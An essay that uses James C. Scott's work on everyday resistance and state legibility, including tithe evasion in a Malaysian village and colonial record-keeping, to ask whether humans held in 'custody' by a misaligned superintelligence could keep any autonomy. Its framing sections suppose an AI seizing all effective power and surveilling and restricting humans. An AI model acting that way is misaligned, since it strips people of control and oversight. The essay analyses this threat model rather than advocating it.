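# Everyday resistance under colonial rule and under superintelligent surveillance

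## What is the argument about resistance, ignorance and a superintelligent overseer?

The political scientist James C. Scott used the term "everyday resistance" for quiet, deniable acts that reduce what a ruler can take without open defiance, such as dragging one's feet, under-reporting a crop, pilfering or running away. People under colonial rule, slavery and landlordism used such acts to keep some control over their lives. A newer question is whether anything similar could survive under an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human government.

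A household owes the state a tenth of its harvest. It reaps fifty sacks of grain but declares only thirty, so it hands over three sacks and keeps two that it owes. The collector comes once a year, has no reliable map of the fields, and relies on the household's word for the yield. If the collector were replaced by a machine that missed nothing, and it had monitored the fields since sowing, measured the weight of the crop, and recorded the family agreeing to declare thirty sacks, would the household lose the two sacks?

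An overseer (whoever monitors and rules a population) might use a superintelligent machine to remove the ignorance that everyday resistance relies on, but knowing about hidden grain is not enough to collect it. A collector must notice that grain is missing (detection), trace the loss to a particular household (attribution), and distinguish hiding from blight or a miscount (interpretation). He must then punish the household or seize the grain without using more resources than his superiors will allow (enforcement). He may still hold back if the village has leverage, meaning it can hurt the state by withholding next year's crop or labour. The machine would handle detection and attribution, and probably interpretation, but better surveillance would not supply soldiers or free the state from needing next year's crop. So even if an overseer could see everything, it would not follow that resistance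 would end.

### Scott's four books

Scott (1936–2024) taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and then at Yale, where he was professor of political science and anthropology and directed the Agrarian Studies Program. The New York Times called him the "unofficial founder" of resistance studies, according to the Political Science Now obituary, *Renowned Sterling Professor Emeritus of Political Science James C. Scott Dies*. In *The Journal of Resistance Studies' Interview with James C Scott* (Vinthagen 2020), he said he started out as a left-wing admirer of wars of national liberation, then noticed that successful revolutions tended to leave behind a stronger and often more brutal state than the one they had overthrown. This disappointment led him to study what peasants did during the long periods when no revolution was possible.

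Scott spent fourteen months between 1978 and 1980 in a rice-growing village in Kedah, Malaysia. *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), his book about the village, described people who almost never confronted their landlords or the state, yet withheld most of the grain due under an official tithe. *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, an article from 1989, gives his fullest short definition of resistance by a lower class. It is any act by members of that class that is intended either to soften or deny the claims of those above them (rents, taxes, deference) or to advance claims of their own. Because the definition depends on intention, an attempt that fails still counts. Resistance does not have to be organised, but it does require the cooperation of others, as when a slave who pilfers needs the other slaves to keep quiet about it.

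*Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) extended the idea from one Malaysian village to slaves, serfs and subordinate people generally. Its central distinction is between the public transcript, which is what subordinates and rulers say and do in each other's presence, and the hidden transcript, which is what subordinates say and do among themselves, out of the ruler's sight and hearing. A household bows to the collector in the yard and jokes about him at the well. Through the joking, the family learns that its neighbours also under-report and that none of them will inform. Part of the book's evidence comes from literature. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), a review, notes that Scott drew on dozens of texts, by George Eliot, Orwell and Kundera among others, and treats them as useful chiefly for making the hidden transcript vivid. Novels can do that well, but they are weaker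 evidence of how often real tenants behaved this way.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott looked at the same struggle from the ruler's side. He asked why states so persistently try to settle mobile peoples, and concluded that they were arranging the population to simplify "taxation, conscription, and prevention of rebellion" (quoted in *High modernism and expert knowledge*, 2010). He called this aim legibility. A population is legible to the degree that a ruler can identify, count, locate and compare its people and their property. People or practices are illegible when a ruler cannot identify, count or understand them. Premodern states were "partially blind" (quoted in Rinehart, *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, 2024) because they knew very little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, whereabouts or identity.

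*Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) opens with the example of officials in Prussia and Saxony who, from about 1765 to 1800, set out to reduce a forest to the timber revenue it would yield each year. One of them, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail, then counted the nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Foresters could use this inventory to estimate the whole forest. The method worked by ignoring nearly everything else there, including the fodder, medicinal bark and grazing on which villagers lived. Foresters then replanted with few species, all of one age, in straight rows, until the forest resembled their tables. People nearby still grazed animals and took firewood, because the area was too large to police.

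This kind of state gained its overview by ignoring details, which left villagers room to act unobserved. A superintelligent overseer with enough memory and attention to follow every tree, and everyone who gathers wood under it, would have no obvious need to ignore anything. It could also do what the foresters did and rebuild the world to make it easier to watch.

*Scotts social imagination* (2010) identifies Scott's interest in hill peoples and valley kingdoms as one of the sources of *Seeing Like a State*. That interest became the whole subject of *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). Scott argued that the hill peoples of upland Southeast Asia descended from people who had fled taxes, slavery, conscription, epidemics and war in the lowlands over several centuries, and were not a primitive remnant. In his account, these ancestors shaped their farming, their politics and even their lack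 of writing to stay out of the state's reach. The thesis annoyed many anthropologists. Vinthagen thinks it has survived their attacks, but adds that this way of life is now in danger because states have finally learned to extend their control into the hills. If so, distance from the state's agents protected these people at least as much as being hard to record did.

Vinthagen asked Scott whether resistance that an employer knows about, such as habitual slow work, could still count as everyday resistance. Scott answered that by his definition it could not, since everyday resistance has to be hidden or disguised. Taken literally, this settles the AI question by definition, because nothing is hidden from an overseer that sees everything, so no everyday resistance could remain. But Scott also described everyday resistance to Vinthagen more loosely, as resistance that cannot speak its name or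 decides not to. That could include a labourer who works slowly in full view of the foreman but hides the reason. The more important question is whether people would keep any control over their lives, regardless of whether that counts as everyday resistance.

### Survival under a misaligned superintelligence

A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans whose goals differ from those humans would want it to have. Many people who worry about such a system expect it to kill everyone, which would leave no one to resist. The argument here concerns a kind of custody in which humans stay alive, perhaps in comfort, but the AI holds all effective power and humans have no prospect of getting it back. Writers on permanent totalitarian rule have imagined human regimes with similar control.

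*Permanent disempowerment is the baseline* argues that custody is a likely outcome of the present course of AI development. Keeping humanity alive would take a tiny share of the resources a superintelligence could command, so a very slight regard for human welfare, picked up from training on human writing, might be enough. The essay compares this with the regard humans would probably have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they would not let die out if they could save it safely and with few resources. One reader objected that a billionaire could give any particular stranger a few dollars but does not. Another called the balance fragile, since an AI that valued humans slightly less would let them go extinct and one that valued them slightly more would share power with them. These are good objections to treating custody as the expected result, but they don't rule it out, and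 the argument about resistance only requires that custody be possible.

Writers on AI risk use colonial history because it offers well-documented cases of a stronger society taking over a weaker one and then deciding its future. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, lists several. British settlers in Australia seized land and treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible. European states divided Africa by negotiating among themselves. The East India Company arrived to trade and acquired its own army, revenue service and laws long before formal imperial rule. The essay uses these cases to show how the weaker side loses power. It says much less about the later period in which everyday resistance belongs, when the conqueror has to collect taxes, find labourers and keep order among people whose language he may not speak.

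The comparison is weakest on what the overseer wants from its subjects. Colonial governments wanted grain and labour, but according to *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, a technologically mature superintelligence would have no practical use for humans at all. The essay draws this contrast with conquered populations as reassurance, since an overseer that extracts nothing has no reason to work anyone to death. But such an overseer also loses nothing when people refuse to work for it, so they have no leverage. People would also be resisting different things. Scott's peasants withheld grain and labour, while people in custody would more likely evade restrictions, such as a ban on building a rival AI. An overseer may have strong reasons to enforce such a ban even if it needs nothing from the people it governs.

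### The argument in premises

Put as strongly as its parts allow, the argument runs like this.

1. Subject peoples under colonial rule and similar kinds of domination kept zones of autonomy, areas of life in which they and not their rulers decided what happened.
2. Those zones depended on the rulers' ignorance.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would not be ignorant of the people it ruled.
4. Therefore the zones would close under a misaligned superintelligence.

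The main problem is that "depended" is ambiguous. If it means that the zones would have closed as soon as the rulers knew about them, the conclusion follows fairly directly, given an overseer that wants to close the zones and has the means to do so, but the claim about the past becomes very demanding. If it means only that ignorance helped, the claim is much easier to believe, but the conclusion no longer follows, because zones that also relied on the difficulty of enforcement or the ruler's need for labour might outlast the ignorance. The same reasoning can make things worse for humans. If some zones stayed open because people had leverage over their rulers, a superintelligence that needs nobody's labour could close those zones even with incomplete knowledge.

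An all-seeing overseer might also leave the two sacks of grain alone because it does not care about them. The household would then eat as well as before, but it would keep the grain only with the overseer's permission, which the overseer could withdraw at any time.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The claim that subject peoples kept zones of autonomy is historical, and it is hard to document because a family that hides its grain successfully leaves no record of having done so. Scott advised historians to look for indirect traces, such as falling grain deliveries from a district, unexplained drops in livestock counts, and unfilled conscription quotas. These traces are evidence, but a drought can also reduce deliveries, so historians have the same difficulty as tax collectors in telling whether grain was hidden or never grown.

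Showing that the zones depended on ignorance requires comparison, ideally between rulers who learned what their subjects were doing and rulers who did not. Scott's own cases already count against the strong reading of this claim. Stalin knew about the resistance of Soviet grain growers, and wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that they were waging a "quiet" war against the state. The state broke that resistance with collectivisation, deportations, executions and famine, which killed ten million people by Scott's conservative estimate. Knowledge made the repression easier to aim, but the state's willingness to inflict death on this scale decided the outcome in the 1930s. Even this did not produce willing work, and decades later workers on collective farms were still shirking and diverting their labour to private plots, with the connivance of petty officials.

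The claim that a superintelligence would not be ignorant draws on what AI systems can already learn about people, and on theoretical limits to observing and predicting them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has sharply reduced the cost and labour of sustaining mass surveillance. A state no longer needs a human watcher for every few people it watches. Cheaper surveillance still falls short of complete knowledge. Rinehart warns against assuming that abundant data has solved legibility, and cites a 2019 survey in which only 13 per cent of Facebook users said the platform's advertising categories described them very accurately. But a 2019 advertising system is poor evidence about current AI, let alone a superintelligence.

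The historical premises carry a further risk because most of Scott's own cases are not colonial. Malaysia had been independent for two decades when he did his fieldwork there, and its ruling party wanted the villagers' votes. His other leading examples in the 1989 article are slaves and army deserters in the American Confederacy, and peasants in China, Hungary and the Soviet Union. The hill peoples of *The Art of Not Being Governed* were mainly avoiding the wet-rice kingdoms in the valleys. The 1989 article contains little about colonies beyond a remark that colonial states turned customary gathering into a crime by declaring forests government property.

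The differences between slavery, socialist states and colonial rule could matter a lot. A slaveholder might live within sight of the people he owned, and a socialist state was at once the peasant's employer, buyer, lender and tax collector. A colonial governor usually did not depend on villagers' votes. Evidence from colonial cases is needed to show whether his subjects hid their crops and labour in the same ways, and whether he let them because he did not know or because he lacked the means to stop them.

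## How does everyday resistance work?

Scott did his fieldwork in a Kedah village that he calls by the pseudonym Sedaka. *Everyday forms of peasant resistance* reports that it had 74 households and 352 people, most of them dependent on rice. In 1979 the poorer half of the village owned three per cent of the rice land that villagers held, while the ten richest households owned more than half of it. Just over half of households lived below the government's poverty line.

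In *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott (1985) admits that he was new to anthropology. He and his family shared a house with Haji Kadir, the richest farmer in the village, and Haji Kadir's family. Scott threshed rice alongside the labourers and took notes during conversations or just after them, using a tape recorder only for formal speeches. He visited every family to ask what it earned, and neighbours usually came to listen. If a poor man said he had made M$150 (Malaysian dollars) from threshing, a richer neighbour might tell him it must have been at least M$200. Nobody openly contradicted a rich farmer about his yield, but over the next few days poorer villagers would tell Scott privately that the true figure was higher. He stayed for four crop seasons and checked these claims against what he saw and what employers and workmates told him. The disputed figures were seldom more than ten per cent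 above or below the average. In his last two months he presented a short spoken version of his findings to villagers, collected their objections, and worked many of them into the book.

This makes his evidence on wages and harvests unusually good for a single village. It is thinner on theft, which he avoided asking about directly because the questions could be dangerous. Poor villagers may also have been careful about what they told a man who lived with Haji Kadir.

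### Machines and wages

Farmers in the district began growing two rice crops a year in the early 1970s, and at first almost everyone gained. Then large farmers started hiring combine harvesters. People cut and threshed virtually all of the region's rice by hand in 1975, but by 1980 combines harvested about 80 per cent of it, and wages from rice work had fallen by nearly half. The machines also ground up the stalks that poor families used to glean, and made it easier for landlords to dismiss their tenants and farm the land themselves.

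Some people attacked the combines at night. They threw batteries into irrigation ditches, smashed carburettors, put sand in the fuel tanks and jammed the augers with wire and nails, but stole nothing. A few miles south of Sedaka, a group of poor people asked a night watchman who owned the combine he was guarding. When he said it belonged to a Chinese syndicate, they ordered him down and burned the machine. Police arrested two young men the next day but soon released them for lack of evidence. When officers investigated the early attacks, villagers claimed to know nothing, and the authorities never prosecuted anyone. By 1979, better guarding and public warnings had nearly ended the sabotage.

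Women in Sedaka tried a boycott. Combines could cut rice, but farmers still relied on gangs of six to nine women to transplant the seedlings by hand. Three of the village's five gangs said through go-betweens that they were reluctant to plant for anyone who had hired a combine. When the 1977 planting season came, they stalled without ever refusing. The head of the gang would tell an offending farmer that she was busy and could not get to his land just yet, while his seedlings grew too old in the nursery bed. After more than two weeks, six large farmers let it be known that they were arranging for planters from outside. The women, afraid of losing the work for good, quickly sent word that they would plant after all.

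The farmers had heard the rumours of a boycott and knew which gangs were putting them off. The excuses spared the women an open quarrel with people they would need to work for again. The boycott failed because the farmers could find other workers. Women from Sedaka were themselves planting fields as far as thirty miles away, and at least once they learned they had unknowingly broken another village's boycott.

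The struggle over threshing was less dramatic and went on every season. Threshers earned about M$2 a sack in 1979 for beating sheaves of rice over a tub. Two or three strokes knocked loose 80 to 90 per cent of the grain, but getting most of the rest could take six or seven. A man who moved on after three strokes might fill ten sacks in a day and earn M$20, compared with M$10 or M$12 for thorough work, and the women in his family could glean what he left behind. So the farmer walked round the field all day watching his threshers. He could not watch every tub at once, and the men used fewer strokes when he reached the far corner or when the matting around the tub blocked his view. He could still check the discarded sheaves and decline to hire a careless man the next season.

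Sometimes the workers had more bargaining power than the farmers. Heavy rain flattened much of the 1979 irrigated crop, so farmers had to harvest it by hand or lose it. On two farms the threshers agreed to stay away and sent word that they were sick or had urgent work elsewhere. Neither farmer tried to hire other villagers, because both knew that none would come. These walkouts helped to set a new minimum rate of M$3 a sack.

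### The tithe

The villagers and the state struggled over the Islamic tithe, or zakat, a tenth of the gross harvest paid in grain and meant for charity and religious education. Until 1960 people gave it locally and voluntarily. The provincial authorities then took over collection and required farmers to register their acreage and yields.

Scott describes four ways of evading the tithe. Some farmers, especially smallholders and tenants, refused to register their land. Others registered but under-reported their acreage or their crop. Some of these then delivered less rice than even their false declarations required. Farmers also handed over their worst rice, which was spoiled by damp, already sprouting, or mixed with straw and stones to add weight. In a local sample that Scott thought was probably representative, the state received less than a fifth of the legal tenth, or less than two per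 cent of the harvest.

The Malay villagers did not riot, march or petition against the tithe, and it officially stayed in force, so the government had no organisation to ban and no leaders to arrest or buy off. The villagers also had reasons to resist beyond keeping their rice. Businessmen, officials, landlords who did not farm and growers of other crops did not pay the tithe, and no tithe rice had ever come back to the village for its poor. Most villagers still made private tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest labourers. *Resistance without Protest and without Organization* (Scott, 1987) compares the Malay case with French peasants' resistance to the Christian tithe, which lasted more than three centuries.

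The villagers succeeded partly because the authorities chose not to enforce the tithe more strictly. Scott writes that they could have collected more if they had prosecuted thousands of cases, raised the penalties and hired more staff, although this might have cost more than it brought in. They held back because the ruling party was competing for Muslim votes and judged that it could not risk alienating its rural supporters. Officials' inability to measure each family's harvest does not fully explain the villagers' success, since anyone who compared actual yields with tithe receipts could see that most of the grain was missing.

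The lack of records still helped the villagers, because many of the extra staff would have had to find out whose fields yielded what, which made enforcement more expensive. Time also helped them. Scott notes that once evasion becomes customary, people come to expect it, and a government that then starts to enforce the rules seriously does itself more political damage than it would have at the start.

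### Poaching and neighbours who kept quiet

Poaching was almost certainly the most popular crime in England between about 1650 and 1850. It covered far more than game. Cottagers and labourers took turf, brushwood, rushes, clay and coal from land that the gentry or the crown claimed, and grazed their animals on it. Much of this was customary until changes in property law made it a crime. Gamekeepers could not watch whole forests, and one who came upon poachers was likely to face several at once. Scott, drawing on the historian E. P. Thompson, writes that poachers threatened and beat keepers, burned their cottages and occasionally killed them, which frightened many other keepers into doing nothing.

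Poachers were hard to catch because the forests were large and their neighbours kept quiet. Local people had a fair idea of who was poaching, and Scott argues that catching offenders would have been simple if their neighbours had been hostile to them and willing to testify. But most neighbours approved of poaching or at least tolerated it, and no one had to organise their silence.

Fear could keep people quiet too. Haji Kadir once saw someone stealing a sack of rice at night from a neighbour's field and was certain who it was. He neither stopped the thief nor told the neighbour. He explained to Scott that the thief had seen him, would know who had informed, and would steal from him next. Nobody in Sedaka had ever reported a rice theft to the police.

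Poor villagers also punished disloyalty among themselves. One man, Samat, offered a poor neighbour's landlord a higher rent and got part of the land she was renting. Five years later her family still would not speak to his, and some villagers blamed her for a quiet boycott of his shop.

This kind of silence protects people only from a ruler who depends on witnesses. An overseer that had watched the thief carry off the sack would not need Haji Kadir's testimony, so his fear of reprisals would no longer protect the thief.

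### What control requires

Splitting control into detection, attribution, interpretation and enforcement is an addition to Scott's account. It comes from asking where the landlord or ruler got stuck in each case.

The farmer at the edge of his field had trouble detecting resistance because he could not tell how many strokes each sheaf had received. The owners of the burned combine could easily detect the damage, but attribution failed because the police could not tie the fire to anyone with evidence that would hold up.

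The meaning of an act such as stealing grain depends on how the people involved interpret it. In *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which someone who sees only an eyelid closing and opening cannot tell a twitch from a wink. Poor families in Sedaka sometimes killed a rich neighbour's chickens or goats after the animals had eaten their rice or vegetables. They left the carcass, which Muslims could not eat because the animal had not been slaughtered properly. Villagers could recognise this as a protest, but a visiting official would not have.

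The rice thefts got past all of these obstacles and still went largely unpunished. The farmers who lost rice knew it was gone, and in private they regularly named the same three men. They also knew that the thieves were poor and that some of the poor felt cheated. They took revenge in small ways, by refusing suspects work, land and loans. A few consulted a medicine man, who would see the suspect's face in specially prepared water, so that word would reach the thief without anyone accusing him. But the farmers did not dare go to the police, because they feared losing more rice. The tithe officials were in a similar position on a larger scale, except that they feared losing an election.

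A ruler who is willing to punish the innocent needs less information. In the eighteenth century Parliament made it a capital offence to be in the woods in disguise, on the assumption that anyone dressed that way was a poacher, so keepers no longer had to catch a man with a deer. Soviet officials who seized grain whatever the local consequences had little need to know which families were hiding it and which had none. Better surveillance would let a ruler punish more selectively, which could make life safer for people who obey while closing off ways to disobey.

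### Safety in numbers

Suppose that a household owes 80 kg of rice. If it hands over the rice, it loses 80 kg for certain. If it hides the rice and an inspector finds it, the household loses grain and fines worth 400 kg in total, but otherwise it loses nothing. With a probability of discovery *p*, the average loss from hiding is 400*p* kg, which is less than 80 kg when the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent.

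Now suppose the state can carry out 200 inspections a year, and an inspection always finds whatever rice a household has hidden. If there are 200 evaders and officials know who they are, each faces a 100 per cent chance of discovery. If there are 10,000 evaders, the officials can still inspect only 200 of them, so the chance for each falls to 2 per cent. A household that hides its rice then loses 8 kg on average, against 80 kg if it pays. Even a complete list of the 10,000 names would not change this, because the officials lack the inspectors to act on it.

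The tipping point is 1,000 evaders, where 200 inspections produce a risk of 20 per cent. Once there are more evaders than that, a household does better to hide than to pay, and each additional evader lowers the risk for the others. This is why Scott writes that everyday resisters find safety in numbers and that successful resistance builds its own momentum. He describes the same effect among poachers. If keepers punish rabbit poaching less often for a few months, more people take rabbits, and the practice may eventually become a custom or even a right.

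The state can respond with more inspections or harsher penalties. Against 10,000 evading households, it would need 2,000 inspections to restore the 20 per cent risk. If it kept to 200 inspections, it could raise the penalty to 4,000 kg, fifty times what each household hid, but few families could hand over that much. Hanging a man for being in disguise near deer follows the same logic, since the enormous penalty made up for the low chance of catching him.

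Real households consider the risk of ruin as well as the average outcome. Lahusen, in *Everyday Peasant Resistance 'Seen from Below'*, explains Scott's earlier argument that peasants who live close to hunger put safety first and avoid choices that might ruin them, even if those choices would leave them with more on average. For a family that could not survive the loss of 400 kg, even a 10 per cent risk might be too high. Such families would wait until evasion was very common before joining in.

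The calculation also assumes that officials spread their inspections evenly, but an official who knew about every hidden sack could do better. He could announce that he would always punish the first 200 evaders in alphabetical order. The first 200 households on the list would then face certain punishment for evading, so they would pay. The next 200 would then be first in line for punishment, so they would pay too, and so on to the end of the list. If everyone believed the threat and reasoned this way, the capacity for 200 inspections would be enough to control 10,000 households, and the official would hardly need to carry any out.

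Traffic police use a loose version of this. In Scott's example, police who cannot stop everyone stop only the fastest drivers, and the rest of the traffic settles at a speed somewhat above the legal limit.

The households' best response would be to share the losses. If all 10,000 hid their rice, the 200 that were punished would lose a total of 80,000 kg. Shared among all the households, that is 8 kg each, a tenth of what each owes. But the households at the top of the list would have to trust the others to compensate them, and everyone would need to agree on the plan out of the official's hearing. Large numbers of evaders therefore give much better protection against a ruler who lacks both information and staff than against one who lacks only staff. No tithe collector in Kedah knew every evader in advance, so households there never had to find out whether they would share losses this way.

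### Does it count as resistance?

Many scholars have doubted that stealing rice or working slowly counts as resistance. Eugene Genovese, a historian of American slavery, wrote that acts such as stealing, lying and shirking "qualify at best as prepolitical". He thought slaves who did these things accepted slavery itself and were objecting to breaches of its customary terms. Gerald Mullin, another historian of slavery, called the field slaves' laziness and pilfering limited and perhaps self-indulgent, and contrasted them with organised schemes to obstruct the plantation. Scott thinks Eric Hobsbawm, the historian of peasant revolt, held much the same position.

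Scott rejects the charge that such acts are mere coping, because he sees class conflict as first of all a struggle over who gets the crop, the work and the land. A peasant who hides grain from the tax collector feeds his family and deprives the state at the same time. For the same reason, a selfish act can also be resistance. The English poacher wanted a rabbit stew and also rejected the gentry's claim to own the rabbit, and he might not have been able to say which mattered more to him. But Scott does not count it as resistance when a labourer survives by stealing rice from another poor man or outbidding him for a tenancy.

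He also argues that resistance can be collective without a formal organisation. Villagers who arranged weddings and exchanges of labour through informal understandings could coordinate a boycott or agree to keep silent in the same way. Such acts can also have political consequences. He points out that mass desertion by soldiers who only wanted to go home has helped bring down governments.

Scott's reply to the charge of selfishness is most convincing about the tithe, because people who only wanted to keep their rice would not have gone on giving it away privately. It is weaker about the rice thefts in Sedaka. Thieves took perhaps 20 to 25 sacks in the 1979–80 main season, less than 1% of the harvest, and mostly from richer farmers. But richer farmers were also the ones with rice lying in the fields overnight. Scott twice heard poor men joke that the thefts were tithe gifts that one takes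 for oneself, and all but one of the victims used combine harvesters whenever they could. He accepts that this does not prove a political motive. Where direct evidence is missing, he infers intention from the pattern of the acts, but by this method almost any profitable way of evading the rich can count as resistance. The political scientist Kevin O'Brien's recent review, *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, lists how resistance differs from survival strategies as a question that still needs research.

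The review also calls for work on how everyday resistance can reproduce power relations as well as undermine them. Scott concedes that this is partly true. A poacher who hides his poaching leaves the landowner's claim to the forest unchallenged in public. But Scott argues that people often hide because open defiance could get them killed, so a scholar who counts only open defiance may be measuring how harsh the repression is. After police arrested more than ninety people at a farmers' demonstration in the state capital in January 1980, opposition supporters in the village of Sedaka worried for weeks that they would be next.

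In 1990, the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod warned against romanticising resistance. She described young Bedouin women in Egypt who defied their elders by buying cosmetics and lingerie, which made them more dependent on men's money and on a wider consumer economy. The same year, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell criticised Scott for treating power as something that constrains people's behaviour from outside but leaves their minds free.

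Evidence from Sedaka supports both sides of Mitchell's dispute. Hamzah, a poor labourer whom Haji Kadir had underpaid, told Scott that he was angry in his heart but could not complain, because he might need to ask for work again. He clearly had not come to believe that the treatment was fair. Yet when the poor criticised the rich, they usually called them stingy, because they held that the rich ought to give work, rice and land to their neighbours. That standard allowed them to condemn a mean landlord without asking why he should own so much land.

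Lahusen quotes a criticism by Christine White, who argued that whether resistance succeeds depends more on power structures than on the peasants' methods. Lahusen defends Scott by saying that his view from below helps to explain relations between classes, which is true but does not answer White. The tithe case supports her. The villagers' methods were good, but by Scott's account the government could have overcome them if it had been willing to use more staff and lose votes. Under a government that did not need their votes, the villagers might have kept much less of their rice with the same four methods.

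## Why did colonial rulers know so little about the people they ruled?

Unlike the tithe officials in Kedah, a colonial governor seldom had to worry about losing rural votes. He could in principle have sent someone to measure every harvest and take the full share, but he had to know who the farmers were, which fields they worked and what those fields produced. Colonial governments often knew none of this precisely, although some spent heavily to find out.

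### How a state makes people legible

A collector who wants a tenth of the harvest must know how big a sack is. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott gives the example of the *pinte*, a French measure of volume that held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil in the eighteenth century. People also fought over how to fill a measure. A feudal lord could raise his rents by a quarter by insisting on heaped bushels instead of level ones, without changing the number of bushels due. An official in the capital who compared two districts could not tell whether one had grown more grain or used smaller baskets. Standard measures remove that doubt, though people may be slow to adopt them. After France went metric, many people marked the old units on their metre sticks.

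The collector also needs to know whose land the grain came from. A cadastral map shows the boundaries of every plot, and a register links each numbered plot to the owner who must pay the tax on it. This works only if each plot has one owner. On a large Norwegian farm, each household held a share in the value of the whole farm rather than a particular field. States generally changed the ownership to suit the map by introducing individual freehold, which gave the surveyor one name to record for each plot.

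The name then has to identify one person. Scott describes an English tax collector dealing with a population in which 90 per cent of the men shared six first names. Clerks added second names to tell them apart, and many taxpayers probably never learned what the clerk had written down. Once surnames became permanent and passed from father to child, officials could follow a family and its property from one register to the next. A census could then list everyone by name, age and occupation, so the government knew how many taxpayers or possible conscripts it had.

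Finally, officials must be able to read what the clerks have written. The French state required wills, contracts and property deeds to be in French, even in regions such as Brittany where many people spoke another language. This let officials from Paris read the paperwork, but villagers who knew no French needed a lawyer or clerk to deal with their own government.

A conqueror could often survey land and people sooner than a government could at home, because the conquered had less power to block it. Scott suggests that Ireland may have been the first case. After Cromwell's conquest, William Petty directed a survey of its land, buildings, people and cattle, while in England lawyers long delayed a general land map.

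### The Philippine surnames of 1849

On 21 November 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería y Zaldúa, ordered Filipinos to take permanent Hispanic surnames. Most had no family name, and they drew their baptismal names from a small group of saints. Clavería complained of the "confusion" this caused. His remedy was an alphabetical catalogue of surnames, which included Spanish words for plants, animals, minerals and the arts as well as personal names. Each town received a few pages, so whole towns got surnames beginning with the same letter. The sequence is still visible in the Bikol region, where it starts with A at the old provincial capital, runs along the coasts and up a river valley, and ends on the island of Catanduanes.

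Clavería wanted the names for a new register of the population. Each local official was to draw up a table with eight columns for each person's first name, surname, age, marital status, occupation, tribute, labour duties and exemptions. A ninth column would record changes, and the official would submit it for inspection every month. Clavería openly stated in the decree that the register would help guarantee taxes and stop people from migrating without permission or hiding from the collector. The register's backers expected it to cost up to 20,000 pesos and to bring in 100,000 to 200,000 pesos a year.

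Clavería foresaw that people might ignore their new names. He told schoolteachers to forbid pupils from using any others, and threatened to punish teachers who did not enforce this. He also forbade priests and officials to accept any petition, deed or application that did not use the official surname. Scott thinks this second rule was probably more effective, since very few children went to school.

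Clavería had meant to attach information to the new surnames, but the registers disappointed him. Many local officials sent in incomplete returns or none at all, and surviving non-Spanish surnames such as Magsaysay and Macapagal suggest that the exercise missed part of the population. Clerks were also supposed to record people's previous names but rarely did, so officials could no longer easily trace who had owned land or paid tax before 1849. A census attempted in 1872 was a fiasco. Yet by the twentieth century the vast majority of Filipinos carried surnames from the catalogue, because more and more of their dealings with the state required one.

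### What the records leave out

Even a perfect register would have left out most of what the villagers knew. Scott argues that officials reduce villages to standard categories so that a clerk can add up the entries from thousands of places. A farmer might say that his plot yields between four and seven baskets of rice. An official who records the ten-year average of 5.6 baskets can add that figure to others, but it leaves out how small the harvest can be in a bad year, which matters most to a family living close to hunger. A field that the land register lists as wheat may also supply its owner with bedding straw, rabbits, frogs and mushrooms.

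Some knowledge is hard to write down. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for know-how that people gain only through practice. His example is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every written instruction exactly and production nearly stops, because the instructions leave out the improvisations that keep work going. A governor with complete files on a village would likewise lack the practical knowledge needed to run it.

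People also change what they do once they know what officials are counting. France taxed houses by their doors and windows until 1917, so peasants built with as few openings as possible. In Russia, reformers before the First World War tried to replace scattered strips of village land with compact farms, and some peasants registered the new farms on paper but kept ploughing the old strips. When the war came, the government did not know how much grain or how many animals it could reasonably demand, so it ruined some farmers while others hoarded.

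Scott's argument is strongest when applied to officials with limited time and paper. No ministry could have studied the customs of ten thousand villages in their own terms, but an AI system that could work from unstandardised records might not need to simplify those customs first. His point about *mētis* is different because it concerns skills that were never recorded in any form.

### Few officials and many go-betweens

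Colonial governments rarely had enough staff to gather even simplified information about the people they ruled. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, counted the European administrators who ran the provinces and districts of 33 African colonies in about 1937. The British, French and Belgian territories had barely 3,000 of these administrators for nearly 90 million Africans.

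| Colony | Africans per European administrator, c. 1937 |
|---|---|
| French Congo | 5,843 |
| Belgian Congo | 15,084 |
| Kenya | 18,697 |
| Gold Coast (Ghana) | 39,219 |
| Nigeria | 56,428 |
| Rwanda | 67,108 |
| Niger | 203,076 |

*Source: Richens. The figures leave out police, doctors, engineers and central government staff.*

Colonial Nigeria had one administrator for every 56,428 people. Working eight hours a day, he would have needed more than four years to spend ten minutes with each of them. An administrator in Niger would have needed about sixteen years.

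These ratios are uncertain. For Nigeria in 1920, the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene gave a figure of 331 administrators, whereas Richens counted 265 names on the staff list. Some officials were always ill or on leave, so the number at work was lower. The population totals are even less reliable, and Richens quotes a warning that any calculation using them amounted largely to "informed guesses". A government that could only guess how many people lived in a district had little chance of noticing that a few hundred had left.

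Colonial rulers' ignorance reflected how little their governments tried to do. *Masters of all they surveyed?*, a Times Higher Education review of Kirk-Greene's history of British administrators, describes colonial rule as a minimal form of government that could manage little beyond law and order. Such a government could get by without knowing much about its subjects as long as some revenue came in and nobody rebelled.

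Colonial administrators relied on chiefs to govern, and where they found no chief they often appointed one. They meant to rule through local custom, so they needed chiefs to tell them what it was. The chiefs and their rivals knew that land and office depended on what the administrators were told. One British official in the Gold Coast complained that little knowledge of ancient tradition remained, but that inventing new traditions had become a "rural industry". Scott describes a similar incentive to misreport in early modern Europe, where states taxed whole communities and left local officials to collect. Those officials understated the population and the cultivated area, and exaggerated storm damage. A chief who had to deliver his people's tax had the same reason to report fewer people.

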